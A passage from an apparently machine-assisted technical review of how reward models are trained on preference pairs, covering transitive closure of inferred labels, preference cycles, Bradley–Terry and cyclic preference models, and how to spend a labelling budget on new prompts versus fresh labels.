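2. Rank the responses by this rate, leaving equal ones tied.
3. List every pair that the ranking orders, and train on those pairs.

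The method works well on the earlier example. A and B each won two comparisons and lost one, while C and D each won one and lost two. The ranking therefore puts A and B above C and D, which gives four labels, all correct. One of them, A over D, corrects the judge's mistake of preferring D to A. On an isolated cycle of three, all the rates are zero, so the method produces no labels.

REPAIR differs from transitive closure, however. If the judge's labels are A over B, B over C and C over D, then B and C have the same win rate, so REPAIR discards the direct label B over C, which closure would keep. It can also add labels that no chain supports. If A beats C, and B beats both C and D, the win rates put A above D, even though A beat only C and C did not beat D.

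In the main experiment, training on the refined pairs left agreement with people almost unchanged. A second set of runs tested different ways to estimate the ranking and included a version of the refined data cut to the size of the original.

| Training data | Five-item sets without a cycle | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons | 92.4% | 71.3% |
| Win-loss ranking, cut to the original size | 96.3% | 69.1% |
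| Win-loss ranking, all pairs | 97.5% | 70.5% |
| Elo ranking, all pairs | 97.7% | 71.4% |
| Bradley–Terry ranking, all pairs | 98.6% | 71.2% |

All the refined datasets improved consistency, but none clearly improved agreement with people. The refined dataset that was the same size as the original agreed least with people, which suggests that a refined pair was no more useful than a noisy one, and perhaps slightly less. But the test used only 200 instances, so differences of a point or two could easily be due to chance.

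A test on ranking search results gave a similar result. Agreement with the reference labels, which came from GPT-3.5 rather than people, went from 74.7% to 75.0%. But when a sorting algorithm used the more consistent model to rank whole lists, the correlation with the reference ranking rose from 0.58 to 0.61. Consistency therefore has some value in a judge used to run tournaments or sort lists, even if training a reward model on its verdicts doesn't require it.

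These results are close to a direct test of inferred pairs, and they are discouraging. A large number of extra labels brought no measurable gain in accuracy on summaries from outside the training set. The experiment still differs from T-pro's in two ways that could matter. The researchers trained a model to compare two texts, not to score one, and they created the contradictions by adding random flips.

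Another option is to resolve contradictions with new evidence. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on a family of reward models, describes a process that repeatedly trains a reward model, tests it on human-verified labels, and looks for more examples like those the model gets wrong. When labels form a cycle and conflict with the model, the process corrects them or gives them less weight. The resulting labels had 93% agreement with people on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human annotation alone. The comparison covers the whole process, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from resolving cycles.

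### Cycles as information

Filtering and re-ranking both treat a cycle as an error in a single underlying ranking. Chawla and colleagues instead suggest that a language model's cycles come from mixing several consistent rankings, much as with the three voters. In one of their examples, a model is asked whom a runaway car should hit. It chooses a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

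Their mixture of rankings predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. They also estimated how many rankings each judge effectively used, where 1 means that a single ranking is enough. The estimate was 2.6 for people's answers to the car dilemmas. For Gemma 4 31B, it was 1.0 on the same dilemmas but 3.1 when the model chose the funnier of two jokes.

A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B had an estimated 4.9 rankings when comparing the populations of US cities, a question with one correct order. The extra rankings must be systematic errors, and a reward model would gain nothing from reproducing them. The estimate is also uncertain, because the method became less reliable in simulations with five rankings.

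If cycles do carry information, a reward model with one score per response can't store it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a general preference model that gives each response a list of numbers instead. In the simplest version there are two numbers, which work like an arrow on a clock face. If all the arrows have length 1, the score for A over B is

s(A over B) = sin(angle of B − angle of A)

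and the logistic function turns this score into a probability. With A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, the scores for A over B, B over C and C over A are all 0.87. The model then gives each of these preferences a probability of 70%, which no set of single scores could do.

Inferred pairs would affect this model differently. Its margin for A over C isn't the sum of its margins for A over B and B over C, so the label "A over C" isn't redundant. If the cycle is real, adding that label trains the model against the pattern it was designed to represent.

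Zhang and colleagues tested the general model on artificial cycles, which they built by comparing UltraFeedback responses on a different criterion for each pair. It predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, compared with 50% to 63% for Bradley–Terry models. No ranking can satisfy more than two of the three labels in a cycle, so a Bradley–Terry model could reach at most 67%. On the original RewardBench, the general model also raised the average from 74.9% to 82.3% with a two-billion-parameter base model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an eight-billion-parameter one.

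### Separating the ranking from the cycles

A single arrow per response has a weakness. The members of a cycle have to spread all the way round the clock face, but a response can beat only those within half a turn of it. There is no room for a response that beats the whole cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, deal with this in their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model by adding an ordinary score:

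s(A over B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part

The preference score for a pair of responses is split into a ranking part and a cyclic part. The ranking part is the Bradley–Terry margin, which is the difference between the two responses' rewards, r. The cyclic part is a general preference model. A response with a high enough r can beat every member of a cycle. A theorem shows that any such preference function divides uniquely into these two parts, where the cyclic part averages zero for each response over all its possible opponents.

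Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the same 80,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2. The table shows the better of two sizes for each of the newer models and includes only some of the subsets.

| Base model | Preference model | Factuality | Maths | Focus | Ties | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Bradley–Terry | 45.7% | 62.3% | 77.2% | 37.3% | 55.93% |
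| Gemma 2B | General preference | 43.2% | 64.5% | 76.2% | 37.3% | 56.40% |
| Gemma 2B | Hybrid | 47.6% | 61.8% | 79.6% | 39.2% | 57.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bradley–Terry | 64.6% | 64.5% | 90.9% | 73.5% | 70.10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General preference | 66.5% | 62.3% | 94.1% | 71.6% | 70.08% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hybrid | 68.4% | 60.1% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 70.95% |

The general preference model's large advantage on the older benchmark nearly disappeared here. The hybrid model beat Bradley–Terry by 1.7 points with Gemma and 0.9 with Llama. If we treat the models' answers as independent, the standard error of these differences is about 1.8 points, so neither gain is clear evidence of an improvement. Huang and colleagues emphasise the Ties subset, but it has only 102 prompts, and the gains there amount to two prompts for Gemma and one for Llama.

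Even a real gain on this benchmark would be little evidence about cycles, because a single score per response is enough to get every question right. The improvement would have to come from something else, such as the extra parameters. Removing individual components of the hybrid model changed its average by −1.1 to +0.6 points, about as much as the gains themselves. Huang and colleagues also found that the cyclic part didn't average zero in practice, and they acknowledge that it may have learned some of the ranking.

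Researchers have also used the new models to train language models, with mixed results. In Zhang and colleagues' final round with the two-billion-parameter models, using the general preference model raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chatbot responses, from 44.2% to 48.3%. But the responses grew 20% longer, and after a correction for length the win rate fell from 42.2% to 37.7%. Huang and colleagues' hybrid did better, reaching a length-corrected 52.2% with a nine-billion-parameter language model, against 48.8% with Bradley–Terry. But they also changed the training algorithm, so the improvement may not be due to the preference model.

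### Which view suits a reward model?

Treating cycles as noise does little harm when the goal is to choose the best response. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the three voters' labels gives A, B and C equal scores, which is reasonable because the three responses please the group equally. The model can't predict individual votes, but a team that only wants a good response doesn't need it to.

The case for keeping cycles is stronger when people disagree and a language model should reflect their disagreement. Liu, Long and colleagues analyse an alternative to reward models in which two language models compete to produce the response that more people prefer. When no response beats all the others by majority, the best strategy is to vary the answer, which in the three-voter example means giving A, B and C a third of the time each. A language model fully optimised against a reward model tends to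 settle on one response, even if a minority strongly prefers another.

Neither view gives a reason to infer pairs inside a cycle. If the cycle is a mistake, closure adds more wrong labels, and if it reflects a real disagreement, closure adds labels that most people would reject. A builder can often distinguish a mistake from a disagreement by separating the labels by annotator. If each person's labels are consistent and only the pooled labels form a cycle, people disagree. If one judge produced the whole cycle, repeating those comparisons a few times will show whether it persists, although a persistent cycle may still be a systematic error.

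## Would new prompts or fresh labels help more on unseen instructions?

New prompts would probably help most if their labels are reliable. In the experiment closest to this question, a reward model improved more with extra prompts than with extra responses to the same prompts. Fresh labels on existing responses can add evidence and correct mistakes, but no published experiment seems to have compared them with new prompts. Transitive closure adds neither prompts nor responses, so if it improves scores on unseen instructions, the reward model must have learned more about what separates good answers from bad ones from the responses it already had.

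### What a new prompt adds

Suppose a reward model scores responses on two features, correctness and length, and gives each a weight. In every direct pair, the better response is one unit more correct and one unit longer. The margin is

margin = w(correct) + w(length)

so these pairs show only that the two weights have a positive sum. A model that rewards length alone fits them perfectly. In a pair inferred from two of them, the better response is two units more correct and two units longer. The margin doubles, and the length-only model still gets it right.

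If the correct answer to a new prompt is one unit shorter than the incorrect one, its margin is w(correct) − w(length), and the length-only model prefers the wrong answer. A new response to an old prompt could expose the same fault if it happened to be short and correct. Relabelling the old pairs could not expose it, because the longer responses would still be the better ones.

### What the same budget buys

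*T-pro 2.0* found a gain from adding inferred pairs to knockout data. The inferred pairs cost nothing once the tournaments were finished, but the comparisons used in the tournaments could have covered more prompts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* puts the cost of a human-annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70, so 70,000 comparisons would cost $7,000 to $49,000. The table shows four ways to allocate them.

| Layout | Prompts | Responses | Direct pairs | Inferred pairs |
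|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair per prompt | 70,000 | 140,000 | 70,000 | 0 |
| One pair per prompt, judged twice | 35,000 | 70,000 | 35,000 | 0 |
| Knockout among eight responses | 10,000 | 80,000 | 70,000 | 50,000 |
| Every pair among eight responses | 2,500 | 20,000 | 70,000 | 0 |

A team that already has knockout data can try the inferred pairs at almost no cost, but one that hasn't collected its data yet has to decide whether 50,000 inferred pairs are worth having 60,000 fewer prompts.

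### More prompts or more responses?

The most direct evidence comes from *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), in which Hou, Du and colleagues trained reward models to recognise correct solutions to maths problems. One set of runs used all 11,000 training questions, with 5, 10, 20 or 40 sampled solutions to each. The other kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting from an eighth of the total. Both sets include a run with 55,000 solutions (11,000 × 5 and 1,375 × 40).

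They then had each reward model pick the best of 4 or 64 solutions to problems from MATH-500. For a given amount of data, training on more questions consistently worked better than training on more solutions per question, and the advantage was larger when the model chose from 64 solutions. With 40 training solutions per question, performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions.

This suggests that spreading comparisons over more prompts helps considerably. But the labels only marked each solution as correct or incorrect, so there were no preference pairs or chains. Forty solutions to one maths problem may also be more repetitive than eight answers from different language models to an open-ended question. If so, extra responses to open-ended questions would help more than the extra solutions did here.

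Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the benefit of more data grows slowly. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a larger reward model as the judge. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. On 128 unseen prompts, the best improvement they could get by selecting responses with the reward model grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%.

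Transitive closure adds 71% more pairs to an eight-response knockout dataset, which would take 100,000 comparisons to 171,000. On the fitted curve, that increase brings only about 8% of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. So even if each inferred pair helped as much as a fresh comparison on a new prompt, the gain at that scale would be modest. But Aouad and colleagues didn't vary the number of pairs per prompt, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from new prompts and how much from new comparisons.

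Results from other prediction tasks are mixed. In *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026), search systems were trained with a fixed total number of relevant passages. Using one passage for each of many queries gave better top results than using several for each of fewer queries. In *Robust Length Prediction* (2026), models learned to predict the length of a language model's answer. Those trained on several answers to each of fewer prompts matched or beat an older method trained on one answer to each of many. Repetition had an obvious benefit there because one answer is a very noisy measure of typical length. Repeated labels might also help with preferences when a single verdict is unreliable.

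The choice of prompts may matter as much as the number. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) trained a language model with DPO on the tenth of prompts where preferences among responses varied most. That model beat the best one trained on the full dataset, which had needed more than six times as much data to reach its peak. But *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) got better results from prompts on which different language models' responses received similar scores. The papers measure variation differently, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but together they give no simple rule for choosing prompts.

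### Are wide-gap pairs useful?

The responses in an inferred pair tend to differ more in quality than those in a direct pair. If response quality is normally distributed and the judge is consistent, the average gap in an eight-response knockout is 1.0 standard deviations for direct pairs and 1.9 for inferred pairs.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested a wide range of gaps. For each prompt, they sampled 200 responses from one language model, scored them with a reward model, and picked seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven responses form 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets, one for each kind of pair, and trained four language models on each with DPO.

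Pairs with a narrow gap between the two responses worked poorly. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on responses two and one standard deviations above the mean, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 34.6%. With responses two standard deviations above and two below, which was usually the best combination, it was 48.2%. Pairing the best response with the worst gave a win rate about 3 points lower than this. That dataset also had the lowest training loss, which suggests that the model overfitted to easy pairs.

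A knockout tournament among eight responses rarely produces gaps that large. The best and worst of eight are only 2.8 standard deviations apart on average, so most inferred pairs fall in the range where wider gaps still helped.

He and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They had a language model score responses from 0 to 9, then compared training on pairs whose scores differed by 1, by 2 or 3, or by at least 4. Averaged across benchmarks, gaps of 2 or 3 did best, beating gaps of 1 by 1.3 points and gaps of at least 4 by 5.4 points. The responses came from a pool of 17 language models, including the one being trained, so pairs with a wide gap may often have matched a strong model against a weak one. The T-pro team grouped its brackets to try to avoid such obvious comparisons.

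Both studies trained language models directly. Sun and colleagues instead tested reward models, using a stronger reward model as the judge. For each prompt, they took ten responses and paired either the middle two in the ranking or the best and worst. Reward models trained on the middle pairs often failed to select better responses on test prompts, while those trained on the best-and-worst pairs did well.

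Some of that benefit must come from cleaner labels, because the simulated judge made fewer mistakes on wide-gap pairs. Inferred labels can also be cleaner when the judge errs mainly on close pairs. But Sun and colleagues chose which pairs the judge would label, and each label added new evidence, so their result supports collecting labels on wide-gap pairs more strongly than it supports inferring them.

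### What a fresh label adds

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give a way to calculate how much a new verdict is worth. They use Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine a model's parameters. With a single feature, it is

information = (difference in the feature)² × p(1 − p)

where p is the chance that the better response wins. Widening the gap increases the first factor but shrinks the second, because the result becomes predictable. The product is largest when the better response wins about 92% of the time.

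If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C equally often, A beats C 90% of the time, which is close to the ideal. By this formula, a fresh verdict on A and C carries 1.9 times as much information as another verdict on A and B. The inferred label for A over C adds no information to the two verdicts it came from. Closure can therefore identify pairs that are well worth judging, but those pairs still need fresh verdicts.

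A fresh label also checks the inferred one. In the earlier example of a Bradley–Terry judge and two 70% steps, the inferred label and an independent fresh label for A and C are each 84.5% accurate. The two labels agree 74% of the time, and 97% of those shared labels are correct. When they disagree, the evidence cancels out, so a builder can drop the pair.

The best pairs are harder to calculate when there are many features, but choosing pairs by Fisher information worked well in Shen and colleagues' tests with three language models and two datasets. It beat the other selection methods, including always comparing the responses with the highest and lowest predicted scores. In a two-dimensional example, their method often compared many items with a single one, similar to the anchor layout described earlier.

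*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) recommends different ways of arranging comparisons depending on how many are available. When comparisons were scarce, a method based on Swiss tournaments worked best. In these tournaments, competitors with similar records meet and nobody drops out after a loss. Unlike a knockout, this method keeps gathering evidence about early losers. However, the paper concentrates on building better sets of labelled pairs and doesn't show how well the resulting reward models handle unseen prompts.

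Label quality can also decide whether new prompts help at all. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set brought almost no improvement. An eight-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

A judge can also compare answers to different prompts, which gives a reward model information that same-prompt pairs can't. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, points out that adding a constant to the scores of all the responses to one prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry likelihood unchanged. Same-prompt pairs, direct or inferred, therefore can't show whether a good answer to one question should score higher than a good answer to another.

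Sun and colleagues found that reward models trained on 40,000 cross-prompt comparisons selected better responses than those trained on 40,000 same-prompt comparisons. They tested this on two datasets with six language models. The benefit was greatest when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. Shen and colleagues also found that cross-prompt comparisons usually made learning more efficient.

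Part of the reason is that responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than responses to the same prompt. In one of Sun and colleagues' calculations, a judge that labels 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly would get 72.5% of cross-prompt pairs right if average quality varies as much between prompts as it does within them.

An important weakness of this evidence is that both studies used a reward model as the judge. A reward model can score any answer to any prompt, but it is much less clear how a person should decide whether a good poem is better than a correct proof. Two people might answer very differently, and the simulations didn't include such disagreement.

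Cross-prompt comparisons could also extend closure across prompts. Suppose a judge compares the champions of two finished eight-response knockouts, one for each prompt. The winner then ranks above the other champion and the seven responses below it, so one judgement adds eight pairs, seven of them inferred. But the preferred response answers the same prompt in all eight pairs, so a reward model might learn to give one kind of question high scores instead of learning what makes an answer good. No published experiment seems to have tested closure across prompts.

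### Synthetic pairs

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, expand a preference dataset without new responses or new verdicts, as closure does, but their method creates new training points. It works on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents text:

1. Convert the preferred and rejected responses into embeddings.
2. Train a small neural network to compress each embedding into a few numbers and reconstruct it, while keeping preferred and rejected responses apart.
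3. Add a little random noise to the compressed numbers and reconstruct new embeddings from them.
4. Pair preferred embeddings with rejected ones, mixing originals and synthetic versions, and train a reward model on the result.

The team started from 1,000 human-labelled pairs in a dataset of helpful and harmless responses. Each reward model picked the best of 16 responses to each test prompt, and a stronger reward model scored its choices. The table gives the average scores as the dataset grew.

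| Method | Original data | Twice the data | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic embeddings | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.94 | 2.20 |
| New written responses, full training | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 |
| New written responses, small reward network | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.73 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.46 |

The synthetic embeddings did better than new responses labelled by another reward model, although they required no new labels. This shows that adding synthetic data can improve a reward model without new judgements, at least when the original dataset has only 1,000 pairs. The embeddings probably helped because the reward model learns to give similar scores to responses with similar meanings.

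The last row shows that adding more pairs doesn't necessarily help. Adding noise directly to the embeddings also made the dataset eight times larger, but it barely changed the score. If the number of updates grew with the dataset, the extra training did little here either. Unlike either kind of noise, inferred pairs reuse exactly the same responses, so these results don't predict how well closure would do.

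Another way to get more training data from a limited set of labels is to have a model label new pairs. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, on 500 labelled pairs, then used the probe's labels to train language models with DPO. These models performed about as well as models trained on 1,000 to 2,500 original labels. The probe could label pairs that nobody had judged, including pairs on new prompts, which closure can't label because it needs existing verdicts on the same prompt.

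### The missing experiment

To find out what inferred pairs are worth, a team could start with 10,000 eight-response knockouts and add 50,000 pairs in four different ways.

| Version | Pairs added to the 70,000 direct ones | New verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Direct pairs repeated at random | 0 |
| Inferred pairs | Every pair that follows by transitivity | 0 |
| Fresh labels | The same pairs, with labels from the judge | 50,000 |
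| New prompts | One pair on each of 50,000 new prompts | 50,000 |

Every version has 120,000 pairs, so with 120 pairs in each batch, one pass would give every reward model the same 1,000 updates. Because reused responses can cause overfitting, the team should also compare the models at their best checkpoints on a separate set of prompts.

The duplicates control for extra training, but not for how closure reweights verdicts. The fresh-label version contains the same response pairs as the inferred version, so any difference between them must come from the labels. If new prompts helped even more than fresh labels, that would suggest that coverage matters more than better evidence about familiar responses. However, the fresh labels would be on wide-gap pairs and the new prompts would have pairs with ordinary gaps, which could also affect the result. The team could use a separate reward model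 to choose new pairs with similarly wide gaps.

The test should cover both unseen prompts and new responses to the training prompts. If the reward model improved only on the training prompts, it would have learned more about those prompts without getting better at judging responses to others.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) offers a useful design for the test. It reserved 1,000 prompts, sampled eight responses to each, and had two independent reward models score the responses that each trained model selected. It averaged the results over 50 runs, which was feasible because only the final scoring layer needed training. Fewer runs would be feasible with full-sized reward models, but one per version would not be enough, since Malik and colleagues' near-identical runs differed by about a point. Even with 1,000 test prompts, the difference in accuracy between two models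 that disagreed on a tenth of them would have a standard error of about one point.

A second experiment should hold the labelling budget fixed, since the fresh-label and new-prompt versions each need 50,000 more labelled comparisons than the others. It would compare 10,000 knockout tournaments, including their inferred pairs, with single pairs on 70,000 prompts. Both datasets need 70,000 labelled comparisons, so the result would show whether a team collecting new data should run tournaments or label one pair per prompt.

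No published study seems to have compared inferred pairs with either new prompts or fresh labels. Hou and colleagues come closest on the number of prompts, but their data had no inferred pairs. The T-pro team removed inferred pairs but did not test replacing them with duplicates, fresh labels or new prompts.
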